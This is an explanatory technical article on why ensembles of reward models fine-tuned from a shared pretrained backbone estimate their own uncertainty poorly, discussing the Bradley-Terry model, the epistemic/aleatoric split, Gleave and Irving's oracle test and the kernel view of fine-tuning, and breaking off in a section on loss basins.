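# Why ensembles of fine-tuned language reward models give weak estimates of their own uncertainty

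## What is a reward model ensemble's uncertainty supposed to measure?

A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number, instead of text, to score how good a response to a prompt is. Its developers train it on people's comparisons of responses. They then use its scores to train a second language model, such as a chatbot, or to pick the best of several drafts. Human comparisons are expensive, so they cover only a small part of what users might ask a chatbot. On other requests, the scores can be badly wrong but look no different from accurate ones.

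An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same job with small variations between them. Ensembles are the predominant way of estimating how far to trust a reward model's scores, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods from ETH Zurich. Disagreement between the members is meant to show that the data have not settled the answer, so the score is less trustworthy and a human label on that example is worth collecting. Where the members agree, a label should add little. This second inference is unreliable because models can also agree by making the same mistake.

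### From a language model to a reward model

A reward model usually starts from a backbone, a language model already trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used the usual method. They copied the backbone's weights, replaced the final layer with a randomly initialized linear layer that outputs one real number, and fine-tuned the entire network on preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a labeler's judgment of which is better. Their backbones were small versions of DeepMind's Gopher, with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and their training set contained 92,858 comparisons between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts.

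Labelers in this set-up never give a score. They only choose. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and the difference between them is the reward margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 2.2 gives 0.9 and a margin of 2.9 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. The loss on a pair is about 0.11 if the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the response the labeler chose, and 2.30 if it gives 0.9 to the other response.

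### Noise in the labels and gaps in the data

A predicted probability of 0.5 can reflect two different kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin, but a dictionary can settle only the question about the word. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the outcome and more data does not remove it. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge and more data could reduce it.

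Preference data contain plenty of uncertainty that more labels can reduce and plenty that they can't. Labelers might split evenly between two accurate summaries of a post, one brief and one detailed. A thousand more labels would confirm the split but leave the next labeler's choice just as unpredictable. If the training set contains nothing on law, it may also be unclear which of two answers to a question about tenancy law people prefer, but a few labels on similar pairs might settle that.

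Which uncertainty counts as noise depends on the model's inputs, because an extra feature can make apparent noise predictable, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman note. If labelers disagree over brevity because some of them always like short summaries, a model that knows who the labeler is could predict much of the disagreement. For an ordinary reward model, which sees only the prompt and the response, the disagreement remains noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, all of this noise is in the labeler's choice. The reward itself is a fixed function of prompt and response, so uncertainty about it can only be epistemic, as *RewardUQ* explains. Some researchers instead assume that rewards are noisy, which flattens the sigmoid towards 0.5, but a fixed reward is the more common assumption.

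The distinction matters most when someone has to decide what to label next. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take over four years of full-time work. Active learning tries to reduce this work with an acquisition rule, which uses the current model's predictions and uncertainties to choose what to label next. The obvious rule is to pick the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5, but this favors pairs whose labels are close to random. In classification, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) explain in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, such a rule repeatedly queries examples near the decision boundary or in regions where the labels are noisy. Gleave and Irving suspected that preference data are especially prone to this problem, because label noise varies greatly between pairs and is often large enough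 to obscure the epistemic uncertainty.

There is also a mathematical argument for choosing labels by the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Suppose we have a probability distribution over the model's weights and want the label that will narrow it the most. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, show that the expected reduction in the distribution's entropy from a label equals the epistemic part of the uncertainty about that label. They then compared selection by epistemic uncertainty with selection by total uncertainty on three toy problems. After 150 rounds, selection by epistemic uncertainty had the better log-likelihood on test data (higher is better) in two of them, with −1.79 against −1.92 on a curve whose noise varied along its length and 1.18 against 0.57 on a simulated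 two-dimensional system. On the third, epistemic and total uncertainty rose and fell together, and the two methods did equally well. These were small networks with two hidden layers and no pretrained backbone, so the experiments support the principle but don't show whether anyone can measure the epistemic part in a large language model.

### Ensembles, bootstrap samples and disagreement

Nobody can compute the full distribution over a large network's weights, so an ensemble approximates it with a handful of samples. The standard method comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), which trains several networks independently, five by default, and averages their predicted probabilities. In the paper's tests, the ensembles matched or beat Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random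 units switched off.

The members need some source of variation. One candidate is bootstrap sampling, which trains each member on N examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the N in the training set. A typical sample repeats some examples and omits others, so it contains about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that their networks did better when each was trained on all the data. Random initial weights and a random order of examples supplied enough variation.

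A reward model ensemble has much less randomness in its initial weights. In Gleave and Irving's version, every member starts as a copy of the same backbone, with different random weights only in the new final layer. To add variation, they used a simplified bootstrap. For each member separately, they gave every preference pair a weight of 2 or 0 with equal chance and kept that weight in later passes over the data, so each member learned from roughly half the pairs. A fine-tune ensemble is an ensemble like this one, whose members start from the same backbone and differ only in the fine-tuning seed or the data sample.

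Each member then gives its own probability that A beats B, and the disagreement on the pair is the variance of those probabilities. The measure is older than language reward models. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used it in simulated robotics and Atari games to choose which pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior to show to people. The paper called the method a "crude approximation" and said that queries would ideally be ranked by the expected value of the information. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) still uses the variance across five preference models as a proxy for likely error.

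### Splitting the total

A measure with closer ties to the argument about information uses entropy, which for a yes-or-no label with probability p is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. Write p₁ to p_M for the members' probabilities and p̄ for their average. Then

h(p̄) = average of h(p₁), …, h(p_M) + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty of the ensemble's averaged prediction. The average member entropy is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which member was right, so it represents the aleatoric part. The mutual information is the remainder and represents the epistemic part. It is large when the averaged prediction is uncertain but each member's prediction is confident. Houlsby and colleagues built their acquisition rule on this quantity and showed how to apply it to preference pairs. The review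 *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the split as standard for active learning, though *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) questions whether entropy and mutual information are the right measures for the two parts.

The variance splits in a parallel way, by a rule that Depeweg and colleagues also give. For a yes-or-no label it reads

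p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_m(1 − p_m) + variance of the p_m

and the last term is the disagreement as defined above.

Consider an ensemble of four members and three preference pairs. On pair 3, suppose that nearly all labelers would in fact choose B.

| Pair | Members' probabilities that A is better | Total entropy (bits) | Average member entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
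| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 on both pair 1 and pair 2, so a rule that uses only the average cannot tell them apart. Splitting the uncertainty into label noise and disagreement distinguishes them. All of the uncertainty on pair 1 counts as label noise, while about 0.53 of the 1 bit on pair 2 is disagreement. At least two of the four members must be badly wrong on pair 2, and a label would show which. Ensembles were made for this situation, and here they work as their users hope.

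On pair 3, every member puts 0.95 on the wrong response. Mutual information and variance are both zero, as on the coin flip of pair 1, and total entropy is the lowest of the three pairs. An acquisition rule that uses any of these measures will never rank pair 3 above the others, although a label on it would contradict every member. The theorem about expected information doesn't help, because it takes its expectation over the members' own predictions. If no member puts much weight on B, the calculation also gives little weight to the possibility that B will win.

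A little algebra shows how much can go missing. Let q be the true share of labelers who prefer A. The members' average squared error is then

average of (p_m − q)² = (p̄ − q)² + variance of the p_m

If q is 0.9 on pair 2, the average squared error is 0.32, and the variance accounts for half of it. If q is 0.05 on pair 3, the average squared error is 0.81, and the variance accounts for none of it. No measure of disagreement can detect the shared error, which is the part of the error on an input that all members have in common.

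Cases like Pair 3 occur in practice. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) includes a real chatbot reply that was wordy and beside the point. Every reward model in an insufficiently diverse ensemble gave it a positive score, although its true reward, as estimated in the paper, was low. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Gleave and Irving (2022) found that disagreement within their ensembles of fine-tuned models correlated only weakly with error.

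Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into approximation uncertainty, about whether training has found the best predictor in a given class of models, and model uncertainty, about whether that class contains a good enough predictor. Ensemble members that all come from one class can vary only within it. Their spread may reflect approximation uncertainty, but if the whole class is off in the same direction, the spread won't show it.

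### The additive constant

Disagreement can also appear where none exists. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Add any constant to every score for that prompt and all the probabilities stay the same, and so does the training loss. Nothing in the comparisons tells a reward model where its zero should be, and each member of an ensemble may settle on a different one for each prompt. (The scale is not free in this way: doubling all the scores changes the probabilities.)

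Suppose one member scores responses A and B at 3 and 1, and another scores them at −4 and −6. Both have a margin of 2 and put the probability that A is better at 0.88, so they agree completely about the pair, even though their raw scores for A are 7 points apart. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a median or minimum over such scores is meaningless. A standard deviation has the same problem. *RewardUQ*, for instance, draws an interval around each response's average score, with a width proportional to the standard deviation, and counts a prediction as confident only if the two intervals do not overlap. With one standard deviation on each side, A's interval in this example would run from roughly −5.5 to 4.5 and B's from −7.5 to 2.5. The pair would count as uncertain only because the two members' scores differ by a constant, which has no bearing on which response is better.

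One remedy is to compare margins or probabilities across the members, since the constant cancels in the subtraction. The choice between them still matters. Margins of 5 and 9 are far apart, but the corresponding probabilities are 0.993 and 0.9999, a difference too small to matter when choosing pairs to label. Even variance and mutual information, both computed from probabilities, can give different results. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that the two match only approximately, and only when each member's predictive distribution is close to a bell curve of roughly constant width, which the distribution over a yes-or-no label is not. Two members at 0.4 and 0.6 have the same variance as two at 0.79 and 0.99, but the mutual information is about 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.09 for the second.

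A margin requires two responses, but an ensemble is sometimes used to score only one, such as when a single chatbot reply is given a lower reward because the members' scores for it vary. The members then need a common zero. To provide one, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small multiple of (r(A) + r(B))² to the training loss, which pulls the two scores of each pair towards opposite sides of zero. In the example above, both members could move to 1 and −1 without changing their margin. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses, such as toxicity ratings, do not have this problem because each rating fixes the level of the score.

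*RewardUQ* calls centring a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used library for training language models on preferences, leaves the centring term off by default, though the *TRL documentation* includes an example with a coefficient of 0.01. If someone trains several reward models with those defaults and takes the standard deviation of their raw scores, the result will include arbitrary differences in the models' zero points as well as any real disagreement.

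## What happened when disagreement was first checked against error?

Before Gleave and Irving tried it on language, choosing what to label by disagreement between reward models had already saved labels elsewhere. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* covered seven Atari games and eight simulated robots, using an ensemble of three small networks as the reward model. The system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and asked for labels on those where the networks disagreed most. In separate runs, it picked pairs at random. Gleave and Irving read the results as showing that choosing by disagreement made better use of labels in around three quarters of the tasks. In some tasks it did worse than random choice, as the original paper notes.

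Those experiments tested the method under easier conditions than summarization would. In the runs that compared the two ways of choosing, a program supplied the labels by checking which clip had earned more reward in the task, so there was almost no label noise to mistake for a lack of knowledge. The agents also changed their behavior as they learned, which produced clips unlike the ones already labeled. Every reward network started from random weights, and the ones for the robots had just two layers of 64 units.

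Gleave and Irving changed all of this at once by using noisy human judgments, a fixed set of comparisons, and ensemble members copied from a single pretrained backbone.

### Choosing labels by disagreement

The selection test used the middle of three backbone sizes, with 417 million parameters. People had already labeled the whole training set of Reddit summaries, so the researchers could hide the labels and reveal only the 4,096 chosen by each selection method. For each choice, they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that ranked highest under the method's rule. After the first pass, the model trained on the same 4,096 comparisons again in shuffled order. The researchers repeated each run with five random seeds.

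They compared three acquisition rules with random choice. The simplest picks the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. Another, taken from the Atari work, picks the pair with the largest variance between the members' probabilities.

The remaining rule, Thompson sampling, picks one ensemble member at random and takes the data point for which that member predicts the highest reward. It is poorly suited to this task because it was designed for problems where each choice also earns the reward, such as deciding which of several slot machines to play, whereas a summary with a high score need not be an informative one to label. If the rule compares raw scores, the additive constant also affects its choices. A failure of Thompson sampling would therefore be only weak evidence against disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, and the variance rule is the better test.

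None of the three rules significantly beat random choice on held-out Reddit comparisons. The result was the same with a budget of 1,024 labels, and on 2,284 comparisons between summaries of news articles, a kind of text missing from the reward models' training comparisons.

If the runs with 4,096 labels varied between seeds as much as the runs on the full data, this test could not easily have distinguished an acquisition rule that gained a point or two from chance. With all 92,858 labels, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with human labelers 61.8% of the time on the Reddit test set, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3.0 points over five seeds. Random guessing would give 50%, so even the whole training set raised this model's agreement only about 12 points above chance. The smallest model reached 60.7% and the largest 64.8%.

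There is also a reason to expect little from the first rule on data like these, even with perfect uncertainty estimates. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, asked when it pays to label the least confident predictions. Their measure, data efficiency, is the number of labels that random choice needs to reach a given error rate, divided by the number that the rule needs. For logistic regression, and under some assumptions about the shape of the data, they showed that

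1 / (4 × error) < data efficiency < 1 / (2 × error)

where the error is the rate that the classifier approaches with unlimited data. On 21 real datasets, they found the same pattern. Where the error was below 10%, the rule was at least three times as efficient as random choice.

In logistic regression, the information a label gives about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.05 at p = 0.95. If a model is already confident about most of the pool, most randomly chosen labels add little information, so a rule that avoids the confident cases saves many labels. At p = 0.62 the value is 0.236, or 94% of the maximum, so the rule saves very few labels when most predictions are near 0.62.

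An accuracy of 62% is an error of 38%, for which the formula gives a data efficiency between 0.66 and 1.3, where 1 means no gain. These bounds are only a rough guide, because a fine-tuned language model is not a logistic regression on fixed features, but they make a null result for the least confident rule unsurprising.

Gleave and Irving explained that result differently, saying that the rule tended to select pairs with noisy labels. The two explanations are compatible, but neither accounts as easily for the variance rule doing no better than random choice. Label noise that all members recognize adds nothing to the variance between them, so if disagreement measured epistemic uncertainty, such noise should not have affected the variance rule's choices.

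The researchers saw three possible causes. The uncertainty estimates might be poor. The estimates might be good, but the rule that used them to choose comparisons might be bad. Or the comparisons might all be about equally informative, in which case no rule could do much better than another.

### The oracle test

To check the uncertainty estimates directly, Gleave and Irving needed to know how wrong the ensemble was on each pair of responses, which human labels can't show. If an ensemble gives a 0.6 probability that response A is better and the one labeler who saw the pair chose B, the prediction may still be exactly right.

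The researchers got around the problem by replacing the human labelers with a model. They trained a reward model, which they called the oracle, on the full set of human labels. For every pair, the oracle gives a probability that A is better, and the experiment treats this probability as the truth. They then drew artificial labels from these probabilities, so if the oracle gives 0.7, the label has a 70% chance of favoring A. They trained ensembles on a subset of the data with these labels. The labels had realistic noise, but the researchers knew exactly how much there was on each pair.

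For each test pair, they measured the error as the KL divergence between the model's predicted distribution and the oracle's. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For an oracle probability q and a prediction p, one form of it is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If the oracle gives 0.6, a prediction of 0.6 has an error of 0, a prediction of 0.5 has an error of 0.02, and a prediction of 0.9 has an error of 0.31.

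Finally, they ranked the test pairs by error and by the variance between members, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A rank correlation is suitable for choosing what to label, because that only requires the worst errors to come first. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering* points out that the uncertainties can be wrong by any factor without changing this measure.

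The correlation between disagreement and error ranged from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42. The 0.36 came from Gleave and Irving's news articles, whereas the selection test had used Reddit posts. Larger backbones did modestly better. Bootstrapping, which gave each member a different half of the data, raised the average correlation slightly, but the confidence intervals with and without it overlapped.

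Suppose someone picks two test pairs at random and guesses that the one with more disagreement has the larger error. If the two rankings are related in the way that normally distributed quantities are, a correlation of 0.36 means the guess is right about 62% of the time with 42 members. With 3 members, it is right about 58% of the time. Chance alone would give 50%, so disagreement helps, but the guess is still often wrong.

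Gleave and Irving squared 0.36 and concluded that the uncertainty estimates explain at most 13% of the variance in model error. Strictly, the square of a Spearman correlation is a share of the variance in the ranks. The share for the KL divergence itself could differ, because a few very large errors could dominate its variance.

A harder problem is that nobody knows how high the correlation could have gone. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, a comparison of ways to evaluate uncertainty estimates in chemistry, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) drew simulated errors from normal distributions whose standard deviations they had set themselves. Those standard deviations served as the uncertainty estimates, so the estimates were perfect. Even so, their rank correlation with the size of the errors was only about 0.55, and it fell to 0.31 when the largest standard deviation was three times the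 smallest. The correlation was low because a standard deviation describes how large errors tend to be, and any single error can be close to zero even where the uncertainty is high.

The correlation could not have reached 1 in the oracle test either. The oracle removes the noise from the labels, but each pair still supplies only one error.

Rasmussen and colleagues suggest estimating the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach by simulating errors from its own reported uncertainties. For random forests that predicted a property of molecules, the observed correlations were between 0.10 and 0.14 and the simulated ones between 0.18 and 0.21. Gleave and Irving report no such ceiling. Their 0.36 could be close to the best possible value if the true uncertainty varied little between their pairs, but it is poor if the uncertainty varied a lot. The chemistry figures assume normally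 distributed errors in predicting a quantity, so they can't be applied directly here, but they do show that 0.36 shouldn't be judged against a maximum of 1.

The oracle also limits the test, because it is itself a reward model and its mistakes about human preferences are counted as the truth. If it is similar in size to the other reward models, its accuracy is about as modest as theirs. Gleave and Irving do not name its backbone. If it was one of the same Gopher models, the oracle would share any misjudgment that this backbone causes in every reward model built on it, and the test would not count that misjudgment as an error. Disagreement might then track real errors in predicting human preferences even less well than the correlation suggests.

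### Good calibration with poor epistemic estimates

The same reward models did well on a test of calibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Gleave and Irving sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence and measured each group's average accuracy against the human labels. Accuracy was close to confidence for the 417-million-parameter model trained on the full dataset, and across the experiments calibration improved with larger models and more data.

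The host of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, asked Irving about this apparent contradiction in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022). Irving replied that calibration concerns the total uncertainty, while the weak correlation concerns only the epistemic part. The ensemble estimated the total about right but failed to separate the epistemic part from the rest.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the distinction with coins. A model may give heads a probability of 50% because it has identified a coin as fair, or because it cannot distinguish coins biased towards heads from coins equally biased towards tails. Over many coins, heads comes up half the time in both cases, so the model is calibrated in both, even though in the second case its probability is wrong for every coin.

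Preference pairs can behave in the same way. Suppose that every member of an ensemble gives summary A a probability of 0.7 on each of 200 pairs, and that labelers choose A on 140 of them, so the ensemble is perfectly calibrated. This could happen if 70% of labelers would prefer A on every pair. It could also happen if 90% would prefer A on half of the pairs, where summary B leaves out the question that the poster asked, and labelers would split evenly on the other half. In the second case, if no member has learned to detect the missing question, all of them predict 0.7 throughout. Each prediction is then off by 0.2, a squared error of 0.04, but the disagreement is zero.

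A second, independent label on each pair would distinguish the two situations, whereas more single labels would help only someone who knew which feature to look for. In the first situation, both labelers choose A on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the pairs. In the second, they both choose A on 81% of one half and 25% of the other, an average of 53%. The difference, 0.04, equals the squared error that disagreement did not reflect.

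Johnson and colleagues turned this into a method by training a model to predict two independent answers to the same question, letting it see one while it predicts the other. If the model is calibrated, seeing the first answer improves its prediction of the second only when it had not already learned the distribution of answers. The amount its prediction changes therefore measures its uncertainty about that distribution. The researchers tested the method on ambiguous images, synthetic language and a navigation task, but not on reward models. For yes-or-no labels, they also showed that a set of examples labeled twice can give valid confidence intervals even when the model is badly calibrated. In principle, double labels could be used to check a reward model ensemble directly against human judgments, without an oracle.

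Some stricter kinds of calibration still miss the problem. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a criterion called epistemic calibration, which requires that, across all inputs on which an ensemble gives the same set of predictions, the observed frequency equal the average of those predictions. This is stricter than ordinary calibration and would expose an ensemble whose average is too high where the members disagree and too low where they agree, even if the two errors cancel overall.

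The ensemble in the example still passes, because every member predicts 0.7 for all 200 pairs and labelers choose A on 70% of them. Any number of identical copies of a calibrated model would also pass, with zero disagreement. Hoarau acknowledges that this happens because the criterion averages over inputs with the same predictions and does not compare each prediction with the truth for that input. The oracle test makes that comparison for each pair, so it could reveal a weakness that the calibration plots did not show.

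For some purposes the weakness hardly matters. AXRP's interview also covers GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answers questions and supports its answers with quotations. When it answered every question in one set, people judged 67% of its answers plausible and supported. The figure rose to 80% when the developers used the reward model's score, with no separate measure of uncertainty, to decline a third of the questions. Irving thought that a system which only has to decide whether to answer now can mostly ignore whether its uncertainty comes from noise or from lack of knowledge.

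### Was the shared backbone to blame?

Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensembles failed because all the members came from one pretrained model and stayed similar to one another. Testing this would mean training a second ensemble on the same data, with a separately pretrained backbone for each member, and comparing the two. Their paper doesn't include that experiment, but Eisenstein and colleagues later trained ensembles with separately pretrained members.

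The contrast with the Atari results also doesn't isolate the effect of the shared backbone. The Atari networks shared no pretraining, but they also had nearly noise-free labels and a stream of new kinds of clips, and any of these could account for the difference. In the AXRP interview, a few months after the paper, Irving called the work a partial negative result and said the comparison was "a bit confounded by starting with the same model", but he wasn't confident that this was the only cause.

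Gleave and Irving concluded that label selection did poorly largely because the uncertainty estimates were low-quality. They thought the variance rule was unlikely to be the only cause, because it had worked in the Atari study. But weak estimates explain the failure only if better ones would have succeeded, and no experiment in the paper shows that. The researchers could have tested this directly by choosing the pairs on which the ensemble was furthest from the oracle and checking whether labels on those pairs beat labels on randomly chosen pairs. If that had also failed, the cause would have been the data or the choice of pairs by size of error. For future work, they proposed a similar test that would estimate the best achievable result by greedily picking the data points that most improve accuracy on held-out data.

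They acknowledged that the task was narrow. Telling good summaries from bad ones is a much smaller problem than judging open-ended dialogue, and random selection may be hard to beat when the examples are similar. The pool was also a limitation, since comparisons written to be informative might have helped more than those already in the dataset.

These reservations apply mostly to the selection test. The oracle test is more convincing. It removed label noise from the measurement of error, and the researchers found a weak relationship between disagreement and error at every model and ensemble size they tried. The test does not establish why the relationship was weak or how much better a good uncertainty estimate would have scored.

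If the backbone is the cause, there is a trade-off between fine-tuning and active learning, both of which are meant to reduce the number of labels needed. Fine-tuning needs fewer labels because the reward model stays close to the pretrained model, but ensemble members that all stay close to the same model have little room to disagree. Gleave and Irving therefore suggested that several smaller language models, pretrained separately, might estimate uncertainty better than one large one.

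Extrapolating from the improvement between 3 and 42 members, the researchers also suggested that ensembles of thousands might be good enough. Because storing thousands of full copies of the model would be impractical, they proposed either training a network to generate the weights of many members from random noise or fine-tuning only the bias terms, which are a small fraction of a model's parameters.

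Growing the ensemble from 3 members to 42, a fourteenfold increase, raised the correlation by only 0.11. If each further fourteenfold increase added as much, the correlation would reach 0.47 with about 590 members and 0.58 with about 8,200. That pace may not hold, because extra members cannot reveal an error that all of them share.

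## Why do reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model agree?

Reward models in an ensemble agree on a wrong answer when most of their error is shared. Take one preference pair x and write the error of member k, meaning its predicted probability minus the true one, as

b(x) + d_k(x)

Here b(x) is the shared error and d_k(x) is the error specific to member k. We assume the d_k are independent, with mean 0 and variance s². The shared error is then the average error of all the models that the same training procedure could have produced with other random seeds. It depends on everything the members have in common, including the backbone, the training labels and the architecture.

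Averaging K members cancels much of the individual part and none of the shared part:

expected squared error of the average = b² + s²/K

The variance between the members estimates only s², because the shared error b shifts every member by the same amount. If b is 0.3, s is 0.1 and there are five members, the expected squared error of their mean is 0.09 + 0.002, so the typical error is about 0.30. The spread between the members is about 0.10, so using it to estimate the error would give a figure about three times too small. With 1,000 members, the typical error would still be about 0.30.

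If b were three times s on every pair, disagreement would still rank the pairs perfectly by error, which is all we need to choose which pairs to label. The ranking fails when b is large on pairs where s is small. On another pair, for example, b might be 0.05 and s 0.15. The average of five members would have a typical error of 0.08 on this pair, little more than a quarter of its error on the pair above, but the members would disagree more. A rule that selects pairs by disagreement would therefore send this pair to the labelers instead of the one above.

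Adding members makes the estimate of s² more precise. If the d_k are normally distributed, the relative noise in the estimated variance is about √(2/(K − 1)), which is 100% with 3 members, 71% with 5, 22% with 42 and 4% with 1,000. Less noise could explain the whole rise that Gleave and Irving measured in the correlation between disagreement and error, from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42. If so, larger ensembles would add little. We can model the logarithm of the measured variance on each pair as its true value plus sampling noise. The noise has a variance of about 1.64 with 3 members and 0.05 with 42, so the rise from 0.25 to 0.36 implies a correlation of only about 0.37 for an infinitely large ensemble. This estimate relies on two published numbers and a simple model, but it suggests that thousands of members would help much less than Gleave and Irving hoped.

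### Heads on frozen features

The shared error is easiest to trace in a head ensemble. The frozen backbone turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers φ, called features, and member k scores the response by a weighted sum of them, w_k · φ. Its margin on a pair is w_k · Δφ, where Δφ is the difference between the features of the two responses. The variance of the margins across the members is

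Δφᵀ Cov(w) Δφ

where Cov(w) is the covariance matrix of the members' weights.

Suppose there are only two features, the relevance of a summary and its formality. The training pairs often differed in relevance, so the heads learned similar weights for it, with a variance of 0.01. Few pairs differed in formality, and the weights for it have a variance of 0.25. If two summaries differ only in relevance, by 2 units, the heads' predictions of the reward difference have a variance of 2² × 0.01 = 0.04, or a standard deviation of 0.2. If they differ only in formality, by 2 units, the standard deviation is 1. The heads disagree more about formality, as they should, because they had less data on it.

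Suppose two summaries are equally relevant and equally formal, but one contains a false claim. If neither feature reflects accuracy, Δφ is zero and every head gives a margin of exactly 0. Every member then gives each summary a 50% chance of being preferred, although nearly all labelers would choose the accurate one. More labels on such pairs would not help, because no set of head weights can change the margin.

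The members can also agree on a wrong score. Suppose length is a third feature, and the accurate summaries in the training data were usually longer. Every head will learn to reward length, so a long summary full of mistakes will get a high score from each of them. Because the training pairs varied so much in length, the heads will give length nearly the same weight.

Changing the random seed may not even produce different linear heads. The Bradley-Terry loss of a linear head is convex in its weights, and adding the usual penalty on large weights gives it a single minimum. Heads trained to convergence on the same data all reach that minimum, whatever their initial weights. Cov(w) is then zero, so the disagreement is zero on every input, however unfamiliar.

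Without the penalty, gradient descent changes the weights only along directions in which the responses in some training pair differ. Each head keeps its random initial weights along the other directions, so the heads can still disagree about features that never varied in training. With tens of thousands of pairs and a few thousand features, there may be no such directions. Training each head on a different bootstrap sample restores some spread, but that spread measures only how much the weights depend on which labels were sampled, and it cannot reveal a quality that the features leave out.

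### The kernel view of full fine-tuning

A fine-tune ensemble has more freedom, because training can change every weight in the backbone and so create new features. Whether it does so depends on how far the weights move. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked when the fine-tuning of a language model behaves like the training of a linear one. If the weights move only a little, from θ₀ to θ, then the output f on an input x is approximately

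f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) has one entry for each weight in the network, giving the rate at which the output on x changes with that weight. The pretrained model fixes these entries before fine-tuning begins, so they correspond to φ in the linear head, and the change in the weights corresponds to w. Full fine-tuning becomes a linear model with a hundred million features or more, all of which come from the backbone.

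The kernel is the similarity between two inputs as measured by these features:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

After one step of gradient descent on a training example x′, the output on x changes by an amount proportional to the kernel K(x, x′). So the backbone determines, before fine-tuning, how much a label on one input changes the scores of others. If the backbone gives similar gradients for a confident true statement and a confident false one, a label that raises the score of the first will also raise the score of the second in every ensemble member with the same kernel.

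Malladi and colleagues tested this view by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on 14 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, with 16 or 64 training examples per class. On 12 of the tasks, a linear model with the fixed kernel consistently did about as well as fine-tuning. With 16 examples per class, for example, it reached 88.3% accuracy on one sentiment task, against 89.0% for fine-tuning. The researchers also checked whether fine-tuning itself followed the linear approximation by measuring how much of its improvement the approximation reproduced and how much the kernel changed during training. Eight tasks consistently passed these checks. The researchers set fairly loose thresholds by hand, requiring the approximation to recover only half of the improvement.

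The fixed kernel sorted questions by type with 56.0% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning. The backbone's existing features were not enough for this task, and fine-tuning had to change them.

The theory is harder to apply to reward models because it concerns tasks posed as filling in a blank, which is close to what the model did in pretraining. A sentiment task, for example, becomes a choice between "great" and "terrible" after the words "It was". When the researchers instead put a new classification layer on top of the backbone, the fixed kernel fell behind fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where the gap had been only 3, even though they had first trained the new layer on its own.

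Reward models usually have a new final layer with random weights, which the theory explicitly excludes, and they train on far more than 64 examples per class. The random final layer also gives the ensemble members somewhat different kernels from the start, because the gradient for every lower weight passes through it. The kernel view therefore explains how a shared backbone can produce shared errors despite full fine-tuning, but it does not establish how closely real reward models follow it.

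Where the kernel description of fine-tuning applies, methods that use fewer computing resources are subject to the same limit. Malladi and colleagues prove that LoRA, which trains small low-rank updates and leaves the original weights fixed, has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning if the rank is high enough.

### Loss basins and averaged weights

More direct evidence that models fine-tuned from one backbone stay close together comes from blending the weights of two trained models in varying proportions and measuring how well each blend performs. If every blend performs about as well as the original two, the models are linearly connected and lie in the same basin, a region of weights with low loss, but if performance drops sharply at some blend, they lie in different basins.

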